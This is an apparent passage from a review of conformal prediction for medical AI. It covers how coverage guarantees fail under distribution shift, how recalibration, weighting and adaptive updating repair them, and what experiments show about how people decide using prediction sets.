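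Even unanimous experts can be wrong about the disease. In the spine study, Lu and colleagues searched radiology reports for keywords to get the grades they treated as correct. Their 90.1% coverage is therefore the share of cases in which the prediction set contained the extracted grade, even if the radiologist or the software had made a mistake.

### New hospitals and clinical decisions

Random splits of stored data cannot show how a fixed threshold will perform at a new hospital. Zhang and colleagues also tested their lung system on a second collection of 416 patients, but they used 100 of them to recalibrate it. The result supports recalibrating the system at a new site but not keeping the original threshold. When Olsson and colleagues used biopsies from another laboratory and scanner, the error rate exceeded the chosen level.

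Stored data also cannot show what clinicians would do with the sets. Olsson and colleagues estimated the combined performance of their software and a pathologist by assuming expert accuracy on every flagged biopsy. Under this assumption, the area under the curve, a measure of how well a system separates cancer from benign tissue, rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. A real pathologist might read a flagged biopsy differently after seeing the software's output, or pay less attention to biopsies it had not flagged. Zhang and colleagues note that pathologists may override the software's definite answers, with unknown effects on patients. Lu and colleagues suggest that software could either flag its most uncertain spinal grades or hide them from the radiologist, but stored scans cannot show which option would lead to fewer mistakes.

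## When patients or scanners change: how guarantees fail and how they are repaired

The coverage theorem requires new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. To describe how this fails, researchers split the joint distribution of a patient's data X and diagnosis Y in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

They name distribution shifts after the factor that changes:

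| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patient data, P(X) | The disease risks of patients with given data | A hospital starts to see older patients |
| Label shift | The disease rates, P(Y) | How each disease looks | An epidemic |
| Concept shift | The relation between findings and disease, P(Y given X) | Possibly the patient data | A guideline lowers the blood pressure that counts as hypertension |

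A new scanner is hard to classify under this scheme. It changes the images, as in covariate shift, but it can also change how a disease looks, and some of its images may be unlike any in the old data.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* also tested the effect of changing the share of images with tumour in its tissue study, which used the CAMELYON17 dataset. The researchers resampled test images from the three original clinics, and coverage fell short of its target, as it had at two new clinics.

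Overall coverage can depend on disease rates because a single threshold can cover some diagnoses much better than others. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in hospital from first-day intensive care data, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. One system had 89.5% coverage overall, but its prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. If 10% of patients died, coverage of survivors must have been about 98%. Doubling the death rate would then lower overall coverage to about 81%, even if patients within each group were otherwise unchanged.

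### Confident and wrong: the kidney study

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) developed five models for chronic kidney disease using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. He trained the models on 279 of these patients, calibrated them for 90% coverage on 60 and tested them on 61. He then ran them on 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom (23.7%) had the disease.

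| Model | Coverage in Vellore | Coverage in Boston | Boston patients given a single answer | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 100% | 24% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80% | 26% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 47% | 48% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 94% | 23% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 99% | 25% |

The last column follows from the published figures, because the average set sizes imply that no Boston patient received a set with both answers. With four of the five models, about three out of four singletons were wrong, although clinicians would normally read a singleton as a sign of confidence. Logistic regression gave every patient a single answer, and its coverage exactly equaled the share of patients who had kidney disease, the same result as assigning the disease to all 97. XGBoost returned an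 empty set for about half the patients, which could have alerted a clinician, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than a coin toss.

Eniolade calls this a stress test and does not claim it estimates performance in a real clinic. The Boston records come from a small demonstration dataset and lack seven of the models' 24 inputs, so he filled these in with typical values from Vellore.

The drop in disease rate can't explain the collapse. In Vellore, naive Bayes was right about all 23 test patients without kidney disease and wrong about only one of the 38 with it, so a lower disease rate alone would have left its coverage at about 99%. The missing inputs are a more likely cause, possibly along with an error in matching the two datasets. Such an error could explain why all five models ranked the Boston patients at or near the level of chance, which is surprising because Eniolade defined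 kidney disease there with an equation based on blood creatinine, and creatinine was also an input to the models.

### The same shift can do very different damage

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared eight prediction tasks that were all disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic at the same time. The data came from a supply chain, so the results apply to medicine only by analogy. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July and tested them on later ones, with 50 training runs per task. At a target of 90%, average test coverage ranged from 12.4% to 99.9%.

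The worst results came from models that relied heavily on one unstable input, such as a document number that was almost always new in the later records. Across 16 tasks in nine fields, models tended to lose more coverage when a larger share of their total reliance fell on their top input (rank correlation 0.85). Measuring this share might help developers spot fragile models before release, but the correlation was much weaker for neural networks (0.43), which most image-reading systems use.

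Three standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. Set size was also misleading, because in the tasks that failed worst, the sets shrank as coverage fell sharply.

### Recalibration on local cases

A hospital can repair coverage by collecting new diagnoses or by making an assumption about the shift:

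| Repair | Diagnoses needed from the new setting | Assumption about the shift | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local recalibration | A labelled sample | None, provided future patients resemble the sample | New labels for every site and every change |
| Density weighting | None | Patients with the same data have the same disease risks as before | A smaller effective sample, and weights that are hard to estimate |
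| Disease-rate correction | None | Each disease looks the same as before | Errors in the estimated rates |
| Adaptive updating | One after each case, promptly | None | Control of the long-run average only, and sometimes very long sets |

Recalibration is the simplest of the four. The hospital runs the unchanged model on n local cases with reliable diagnoses and replaces the old threshold with the local score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This works for any shift, including concept shift, and restored coverage in the tissue study. Sample size matters as much as it did for the original calibration.

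Recalibration restores coverage but doesn't improve the model. In the Boston data, always answering "no kidney disease" would be right for 76.3% of patients. A model with no information about the patient would therefore have to list both answers for at least 58% of patients to reach 90% coverage. The sets would accurately reflect the model's uncertainty but would be of little use.

Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, tried to improve coverage using existing labels. They classified brain-wave recordings (EEGs) into six types of event. For each new recording, their method finds the most similar calibration recordings, gives them more weight and computes a threshold from them. They call this personalised calibration and report that it can improve coverage by more than 20 percentage points. At a target of 80%, coverage rose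 from 53% to 87%, while the average prediction set grew from 0.90 to 1.22 labels.

That gain is weak evidence of a repair because it came from a random split of the recordings, which makes calibration and test cases exchangeable. The standard method should have reached about 80% on such a split, and its result of 53% remains unexplained. When Chatterjee and colleagues tested on patients outside the calibration sample, all four methods they compared fell well short of the target on this task.

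### Weighting by the ratio of new to old patients

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reuse old calibration cases when the mix of patients has changed. Each case gets a weight equal to the ratio of the new density of patients like it to the old density:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

For a new patient with data x, calibration case i counts for a share

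w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))

of the total. The software sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest and adds up their shares until it reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold. The new patient's own share counts as an infinitely high score, which plays the same role as the n+1 in the ordinary formula. If all weights are equal, the two procedures are identical.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 75 and 20 are older, but a new hospital sees equal numbers of each. The younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold now depends heavily on 20 people, so it is less stable. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

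(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which gives 100² / 156.25 = 64. The 100 cases are worth about 64.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aerofoils. Over 5,000 random splits, standard intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases but only 82.2% after the researchers shifted the inputs. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split than without the shift. The guarantee is again an average over calibration samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives bounds for a single calibration sample, which depend on how uneven the weights are overall and not only on the largest weight.

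A hospital has to estimate the true ratio from unlabelled cases. That is feasible for age and sex but much harder for an image or an EEG. In the EEG study, weighting did no better than the standard method. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to unreliable density estimates in data with so many dimensions.

The method also needs overlap between old and new patients. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that the new population must not contain any kind of patient that was impossible in the old one. When overlap is poor, the sets grow. In the example, if a patient's kind is 12 times as common at the new hospital as in the old data, that patient's own share is 12/112, or 10.7%. This exceeds the 10% error rate, so the software lists every diagnosis. Images from a new scanner may have no counterpart in the old data, in which case the ratio is undefined.

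Software can instead screen out unfamiliar images and defer them to a clinician. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) shows that ordinary conformal prediction keeps its guarantee after screening if the rule is fixed in advance and the calibration cases have passed it too. But the guarantee covers only accepted images from the same population as the calibration cases, so it does not apply to an unfamiliar image that the software fails to screen out.

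### Correcting for new disease rates

Density weighting by patient data is the wrong repair when disease rates change, because it assumes that the same X-ray always implies the same chance of each disease. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is three times as common with effusion as with infiltrate. If the two conditions are equally common, a patient with this shadow has a 75% chance of effusion. If infiltrates become three times as common as effusions, that chance falls to 50%.

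Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. They weight each calibration case by its diagnosis:

w(y) = q(y) / p(y),

where p is the old rate of disease y and q the new one. The shares have the same form as before, with w(Yᵢ) in place of w(Xᵢ). Since the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the software tries each candidate y in turn and computes a threshold for it. If the rates are known, the coverage guarantee holds exactly.

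Hospitals can estimate new disease rates without new diagnoses. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. At a new hospital, it flags 26% of all patients. If the disease looks the same there, its rate r must satisfy 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.26, so r is 20%. If the old rate was 10%, patients with the disease get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.89.

This method fails if the scanner has changed as well. If the new scanner doubles the false alarm rate to 20%, the model flags 34% of patients, and the same equation gives a disease rate of 30% when the true rate is still 20%. Nothing in the unlabelled data would reveal the error. The method also fails for an entirely new disease, because its old rate is zero.

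Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated three categories whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Standard sets missed their coverage target, but sets built with either true or estimated weights met it. In a second experiment, on wine quality, estimated weights did slightly worse than true ones. With estimated weights, the target coverage is guaranteed only in the limit, as the samples used for estimation grow.

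Calibrating separately for each disease avoids estimating disease rates. If coverage is at least 90% within every disease, it is at least 90% for any mixture of them, as long as each disease looks the same as before. However, the prediction sets can become much longer. When You et al. calibrated by outcome and predicted risk together, coverage of patients who died rose from 16.1% to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients received a set containing both death and survival.

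### Updating α after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped assumptions about the shift altogether. Their method adjusts the error rate used to compute the threshold each time a true diagnosis arrives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used for patient t, and errₜ is 1 if that patient's set missed the diagnosis and 0 if not. The step size γ was 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 10%, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore offsets nine successes, so αₜ stays level on average when 10% of sets miss.

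They proved that after T patients the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

however the data change. With α₁ at 0.1, this is 181/T, so the bound needs about 18,100 patients to come within one percentage point. Most of that allowance is for sets that are too cautious. The same proof limits excess misses to 21/T, which means at most 121 misses among the first 1,000 patients. The reason is simple. Even if the model were wrong about everyone, αₜ would fall below zero after 23 misses in a row, and the software would then list every diagnosis.

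The guarantee therefore protects strongly against misses but allows prediction sets too large to be useful. In Lee's supply-chain data, adaptive updating raised coverage by 72 percentage points on a task with 459 categories, but the sets then contained 74% to 89% of all categories. The guarantee also applies only to the running total of misses, so good months can offset bad ones, and no single disease or patient group is protected.

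A larger γ corrects the error rate faster but makes set sizes fluctuate more. Suppose that after a shift the true error rate is always twice αₜ, so it starts at 20%. With γ at 0.005, the average excess of 10 percentage points halves about every 69 patients and takes about 230 patients to fall to one point. The follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), notes that the best γ depends on how fast the population is changing, which a hospital won't know in advance.

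### Coverage as a warning signal

Hospitals can also leave the threshold unchanged and monitor coverage for signs of a shift. Eniolade argues that an operator who saw coverage fall from 97% to 22% would know immediately that the model is outside its valid domain. *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research projects on this kind of monitoring at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

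Smaller declines take more cases to detect. To detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 80%, a hospital could check 78 independent patients with confirmed diagnoses and raise an alarm if 13 or more prediction sets omit the correct diagnosis. By the binomial distribution, the chance of a false alarm is 4.5% and the chance of detecting the fall is 81%. Detecting the same fall for one disease takes 78 patients with that disease. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital has to follow about 1,560 people to find 78.

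Repeating the check every month for a year would give a 42% chance of at least one false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) solves this with sequential tests, which use confidence limits that hold at all times simultaneously. A hospital can look at the results after every patient without raising the overall false alarm rate. The tests are also designed not to raise an alarm when the data change without harming performance.

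Some of these tests track the running risk (the average since monitoring began), which can delay an alarm. If coverage is 90% for 1,000 patients and then falls to 80%, the running average is still 85% after another 1,000 patients.

Pooling hospitals can hide failures in the same way, since coverage of 95% at one and 85% at another averages 90%. You et al. found a related effect when they calibrated separately for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. With logistic regression, this reduced the largest coverage error between the two groups by 1.9 percentage points in pooled data, but by only about 0.5 points when they assessed each hospital on its own.

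### Late and missing diagnoses

Adaptive updating and coverage monitoring both depend on learning the true diagnosis quickly. This is realistic when a laboratory confirms an infection within days, but less so in cancer screening. The British test of Google's mammography system, for example, used 39 months of follow-up.

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends an adaptive method to delayed labels and finds that part of the error bound grows in proportion to the delay. In the earlier example, a delay of 200 patients raises the possible excess of misses from 21 to about 200, because the software can be wrong about all of them before the first correction. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes another solution for a related algorithm. If labels arrive at most n cases late, n copies of the algorithm take turns, so each copy receives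 the label for its last case before its next one, but learns from only one case in n.

Diagnoses that are never confirmed can be a bigger problem than those confirmed late. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose prediction sets include cancer, they will confirm many of the cancers the software caught but find few of those it missed. Measured coverage will then be higher than true coverage, and adaptive updating will shrink the sets when it should enlarge them. To avoid this, a hospital has to establish the diagnosis for a random sample of patients, including some who appear healthy.

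Other methods monitor for harm without new diagnoses. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true error with an estimate computed from the patient's data, and raises an alarm when cases with a high estimated error become significantly more frequent. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild covariate shifts and is designed to distinguish a concept shift from inputs too unusual to adapt to. But an alarm based on patient data alone can't detect every shift. If a guideline changes the definition of a disease while the same kinds of patient keep arriving, the inputs stay the same, and only new diagnoses can show that coverage has fallen.

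## Experiments in which people decide with prediction sets

Even if a hospital keeps coverage at 90%, a clinician still has to use each prediction set to choose one action, such as prescribing a drug, taking a biopsy or ordering a further test. Hullman and colleagues analyse this step with decision theory, describing a decision by the patient's possible states, the available actions, and a loss for each combination of state and action. The best action has the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by probability.

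### Two patients with the same set

Suppose software lists every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 25%, and its probabilities are calibrated. Two patients with shadows on their chest X-rays both get the set "effusion or infiltrate". No ultrasound scanner is available, so the doctor must either drain the chest with a needle or give antibiotics and wait. Draining a chest with no fluid has a loss of 2, because the needle can puncture a lung. Waiting when there is fluid has a loss of 1, and the right choice has a loss of 0.

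| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of effusion | 74% | 26% |
| Probability of infiltrate | 26% | 74% |
| Expected loss of draining | 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 | 0.74 × 2 = 1.48 |
| Expected loss of waiting | 0.74 × 1 = 0.74 | 0.26 × 1 = 0.26 |
| Better action | Drain | Wait |

Draining is better whenever the probability of effusion is above two thirds. A doctor who weighs the two errors differently would use another cut-off with the same percentages. Someone with no other information about the patient can therefore choose the best action from a calibrated probability, whatever the losses are. They cannot choose it from the set, which is identical for two patients who need different treatment.

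A doctor who sees only the prediction set needs a rule for using it, and Hullman and colleagues show that several rules are plausible. In their example, diagnoses A, B and C occur in 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of patients, and the prediction set is "B or C" at 95% coverage.

- A doctor who uses the set to check a prior judgement might give the listed diagnoses 95% in total and split it by their usual frequencies. This makes B 63%, C 32% and A 5%.
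- A doctor who considers only the listed diagnoses, and treats them as equally likely, gives B and C 50% each and A nothing.
- A cautious doctor looks at the worst result that each action could have if one of the listed diagnoses is right, and picks the action whose worst result is mildest.

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that the cautious rule is best for people who know only the coverage level and want to limit their worst-case loss. In the X-ray example, a cautious doctor would wait with both patients, since waiting can lead to a loss of at most 1 and draining can lead to a loss of 2. This doctor's expected loss would average 0.50, compared with 0.39 for a doctor who used the probabilities.

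That advantage disappears if the probabilities are wrong. If the true chance of effusion in patients like the first is only 60%, waiting is better for them, but the stated 74% leads the doctor to drain. Doctors also have information that the software lacks. Suppose that the first patient has a fever and a productive cough, and that this combination is four times as common with infiltrate as with effusion. If the symptoms and the film are otherwise unrelated, the chance of effusion falls from 74% to 42%, and the doctor should wait. The 74% is a useful starting point, but a doctor who acts on it alone will make the worse choice.

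Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by how often the final answer is right. Accuracy weights all errors equally, and it counts a sensible choice as wrong if the less likely diagnosis turns out to be true. It is still the main measure in the experiments that follow.

### Fixed and variable lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a person or a place.

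In each task, one group had no help, a second always saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw conformal sets, which varied in size but had about the same coverage as the three-label lists. The researchers showed both kinds of list without scores or ranking and told participants how often the lists contained the right answer.

| Task | Model's leading label right | Average size of conformal set | Effect of sets against no help | Effect of sets against three labels |
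|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 20 labels | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions, 10 labels | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names, 10 labels | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The effects are values of Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants. All six were statistically significant. For emotions, participants averaged 59.1% accuracy with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels, an effect of 0.4.

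Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain over fixed lists to the conformal sets being shorter on average and to their length indicating how uncertain the model was. The trial cannot separate these two effects. People gained most when the set contained only one label. In a follow-up with new participants, the researchers lengthened the emotion sets to an average of 2.77 labels. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% in the original trial, but with 50 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

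Participants with prediction sets did better than participants without them, but not always better than the model. For emotions and names, copying the model's top label would have given higher accuracy than people reached with any kind of help. For objects, people with sets beat the model overall. But the model was poor at a few object categories, including bandages and batteries, and in those categories people with its sets tended to do worse than people without help.

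The prediction sets made people faster at classifying names (d = 0.9 against either alternative), but the differences in speed in the other two tasks were not significant.

### Hard and altered photographs

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test. Its 599 participants, also from Prolific, each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with scores, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The sets listed the most likely labels first, without scores.

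The researchers had altered 12 of each person's 16 photographs with heavy blur, snow or frost. They also divided the photographs into easy and hard ones for the model, and then by the length of the set. Average accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets, so the three displays were close overall. They differed more within particular groups of photographs:

| Photographs | Average set size | No help | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
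|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | Not stated | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 5.0 to 28.1 | Not stated | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy altered photographs, the model's top label was always right, so every set contained the right label. People with sets still chose a wrong label about one time in five. Their accuracy was about ten percentage points lower than that of people who saw only the top label, because of either the additional labels or the missing scores.

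Sets helped most where the model's top label was usually wrong but the set was still short enough to search. On hard unaltered photographs, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8 to about 51 labels. On the hard altered photographs with the longest sets, people did no better with a set than with no help, and they did worse than with no help when shown either of the two displays with scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions in such cases.

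The last two rows of the table also show that set length does not reliably indicate which photographs people find difficult. Without help, people were right more than twice as often on the photographs with the longer sets, and the researchers could not explain this. Each of these rows covers only ten photographs, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference.

The experiment tested longer sets under distribution shift, but it did not test what happens when the coverage guarantee fails, because coverage was still 90% on the hard altered photographs that participants saw. No participant faced errors like those of the kidney models in Boston, where about three out of four singletons were wrong.

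### Confining people to the set

Participants in both experiments could choose a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a lenient rule that allowed this with a strict rule that required people to choose from the set. Under the lenient rule, people could also select "Other" and then pick any category. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people on Prolific, who sorted photographs into 16 categories.

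Under the strict rule, nobody can be right when the set omits the right answer. Overall accuracy is therefore c × a, where c is the coverage and a is the accuracy when the set contains the right answer. The participants were right 76.0% of the time without help. At 90% coverage, the strict rule helps such people only if a is above 0.760/0.90, or about 84%.

The strict rule nevertheless gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every error rate that performed well. Participants who were free to choose outside the set probably did so too often when it contained the right answer. The model's top label was right for 84.8% of the photographs, so the participants were usually less accurate than the model. The same rule might reduce the accuracy of a specialist who is more accurate than the model.

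Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also choose the error rate by watching people use the sets, instead of fixing it at 5% or 10% beforehand. Their calibration sample of 120 photographs allows only 120 different thresholds, and their algorithm searches them as follows:

1. It shows a person a set built with the middle threshold.
2. If the person answers correctly, it assumes that they would also have done so with any shorter set containing the right label.
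3. If they answer wrongly although the set contained the right label, it assumes that they would also have failed with any longer set.
4. It moves to the middle of the thresholds that are still unresolved. Once it has a result for every threshold, it drops those that are clearly worse and starts again.

Each answer settles the result for at least half of the unresolved thresholds, so the search needs far fewer answers than testing them one by one. Nobody can check the assumptions in steps 2 and 3 for an individual, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. On average, people were indeed more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy photographs. A hospital would want to run this search on stored cases, because the search tries thresholds that may turn out to be bad.

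Average accuracy can also rise while some patients are harmed. Suppose a doctor alone would diagnose 76 of 100 patients correctly. The software's sets omit the right diagnosis for 10 patients, including six whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly. If the sets help with 14 others, accuracy rises to 84%, but those six patients are worse off. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use conformal risk control to keep the frequency of this harm below a chosen limit. Using answers from two experiments on people, they found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

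### Sets combined with deferral

Software could instead show no set when the set is likely to mislead. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, train a model to recognise cases on which a person is likely to do better than the software, and leave those cases to the person. They also remove those cases from the calibration sample, so the coverage guarantee applies only to the cases the software keeps, and the sets for those cases are shorter. On photographs with 100 possible labels, leaving 20% of cases to the person reduced the average set from 3.75 to 2.36 labels.

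In one experiment, 60 people each labelled 15 photographs. Half saw an ordinary conformal set with every photograph. The other half saw shorter sets for 12 photographs and no set for the other three, where the ordinary set omitted the right label.

Accuracy was 76% with deferral and 67% without. On the 12 photographs that had sets in both groups, accuracy was 88% with the shorter sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference of borderline significance. On the other three, people with ordinary sets chose a wrong label from the set about 93% of the time. People who saw no set were right roughly 28% of the time, a figure calculated from the overall averages. Those photographs were hard for everyone, but the misleading sets made correct answers much rarer.

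These figures exaggerate the likely benefit in practice. Babbar and colleagues chose the photographs so that the software deferred every misleading set and a fifth of the ordinary sets were misleading, twice their target error rate of 10%. Cresswell and colleagues object that test cases picked by hand are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues gave prediction sets to one group of 15 people and single labels to another. Both groups were 76% accurate, but people with sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for those with single labels. On the easiest photographs, people with sets were also more confident in their own answers (8.8 against 7.9), although they were no more accurate. Groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest difference in accuracy, but the result suggests that sets can raise confidence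 without improving decisions.

### Unequal benefit

If prediction sets are most useful when the model is accurate, they will help some groups of patients more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) tested this with human participants. In one task, which used photographs from the FACET collection, the model was most accurate on photographs of younger people. Sets also improved participants' accuracy most for that group, and less for older people and people of unknown age. When the researchers calibrated the sets to give each group equal coverage, participants did worse for some of these groups than they did without sets.

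Guaranteeing equal coverage across groups, which developers often propose as a remedy for unfairness, may widen the gap in people's accuracy between groups. Equal coverage for a group that the model handles badly usually requires longer prediction sets, and people use longer sets less well. The researchers had predicted that equalising coverage would widen the gap for this reason. A developer who calibrates separately for each group should therefore also measure how accurate clinicians are for each group when they use the sets.

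### Choosing how to display a set

The experiments cover some display choices much better than others:

| Display choice | Accuracy | Speed | Reliance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered or unordered list | Not compared | Not compared | With ordered sets, half of the 26 people who said that they trusted the predictions focused on the top labels | Not compared |
| Ten labels with scores, or a set without | Scores better on easy altered photographs, sets better on hard ones | Similar | 25% of people with scores, and 48% with sets, took every answer for altered photographs from the list | Both groups overvalued the display, by about $0.96 with scores and $0.80 with sets |
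| Fixed or variable size | Variable better in all three tasks | Variable faster in one of three tasks | People chose from fixed lists in 94% to 99% of answers, and from variable ones in 92% to 99% | Not reported |
| Ordinary sets, or shorter sets with deferral | 67% against 76%, on hand-picked photographs | Not reported | When ordinary sets omitted the right label, 93% of answers were wrong labels from the set | 7.3 out of 10 in both groups |
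| Error rate stated or not | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |

The dollar figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who asked people how much they would pay to use the same display again and compared the answers with the extra money people had earned with it.

The evidence is strongest for letting set size vary, because Cresswell and colleagues compared fixed and variable lists with similar coverage in a randomised trial. The comparison between scores and sets is much less clear. On the hard altered photographs, the ten-label lists contained the right label for 60% or 20% of photographs, depending on the group, while the sets contained it for 90%. The sets may have helped because of this higher coverage rather than because they left out the scores. A set with a calibrated probability beside each diagnosis would have given the doctor in the X-ray example both kinds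 of information, but none of these experiments tested such a set.

Deferral works like an "undecided" flag, but Babbar and colleagues did not test it alone, because their software also gave shorter sets for the other photographs. Both groups were equally confident, although their accuracy differed by nine points. People misled by the sets were apparently no less sure of themselves.

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverages of 94%, 92% and 98%. The researchers suggest that varying set sizes may help people judge when to trust the sets. The similar percentages do not show this, because a participant who rejected 5% of the sets at random could have the same total as one who rejected only the sets that lacked the correct answer. The researchers told everyone who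 saw a set what the coverage was, so the trial also cannot show whether this information made a difference.

A stated error rate is also easy to misread. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set containing diseases B and D at the 95% level as meaning that the patient has one of them with 95% probability. The theorem does not establish that probability for a single patient. Hullman and colleagues compare this mistake to a common misreading of 95% confidence intervals, which even researchers make. If specialists in conformal prediction describe prediction sets this way, clinicians will probably understand them this way too.

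### How a valid set can worsen a decision

Doctors may rely too much on singletons, which are prediction sets with only one answer. A doctor who reads "90% coverage" beside a single diagnosis would expect it to be wrong one time in ten, but singletons can be wrong more often, as they were for the medical questions in English and Arabic.

Singletons, the prediction sets with exactly one label, sometimes meet the coverage target. On the unaltered photographs in the study by Zhang and colleagues, sets with at most one label contained the right one 96.1% of the time, at a target of 95%. The coverage theorem does not guarantee this, so developers need to measure the accuracy of singletons separately. Their accuracy matters because a singleton gives the doctor no alternative to consider, and because singletons changed people's accuracy the most in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues.

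Doctors may also neglect the diagnoses that a set leaves out. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the software gives calibrated probabilities of 60% for muscle strain, 36% for acid reflux and 4% for a heart attack. If the set includes only diagnoses with a probability of at least 25%, it is "muscle strain or reflux", which contains the correct diagnosis for 96% of such patients. If missing a heart attack has a loss of 100 and a blood test that would detect it has a loss of 1, the doctor should order the test whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1%, as it is here, but a doctor who treats the set as a complete list would send the patient home.

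The experiments with the public make this error plausible. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly half of the people given prediction sets never chose an answer outside them for any of their 12 altered photographs. A separate guarantee for heart attacks would make the software list more of them, but it would also give other patients longer sets. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes sets based on the harm of the resulting action. Its method could support an overall claim of at most 5% severe errors for collections of COVID-19 and skin images. It could not support a claim of at most 1% in any of its three imaging tasks, because there were too few severe cases to do so even with no observed errors.

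A set can also fail to help even when it contains the right diagnosis. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) counts a cancer model's error as "rescued" if the prediction set still includes the right label. This was true of 79.7% of errors across four tasks. In one example, the set shows that a breast tumour's HER2 status, which affects the choice of treatment, is uncertain, so a doctor could order another laboratory test. But the error is corrected only if someone picks the right label or orders the right test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when people with sets mislabelled unaltered photographs, the set contained the right label about 60% of the time.

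### Lay participants and clinicians

Cresswell and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, and Babbar and colleagues all tested members of the public on everyday tasks. Their results show that people can use conformal sets to choose among labels they understand, and that long or misleading sets can reduce or remove the benefit. They do not show whether a radiologist would benefit, or by how much.

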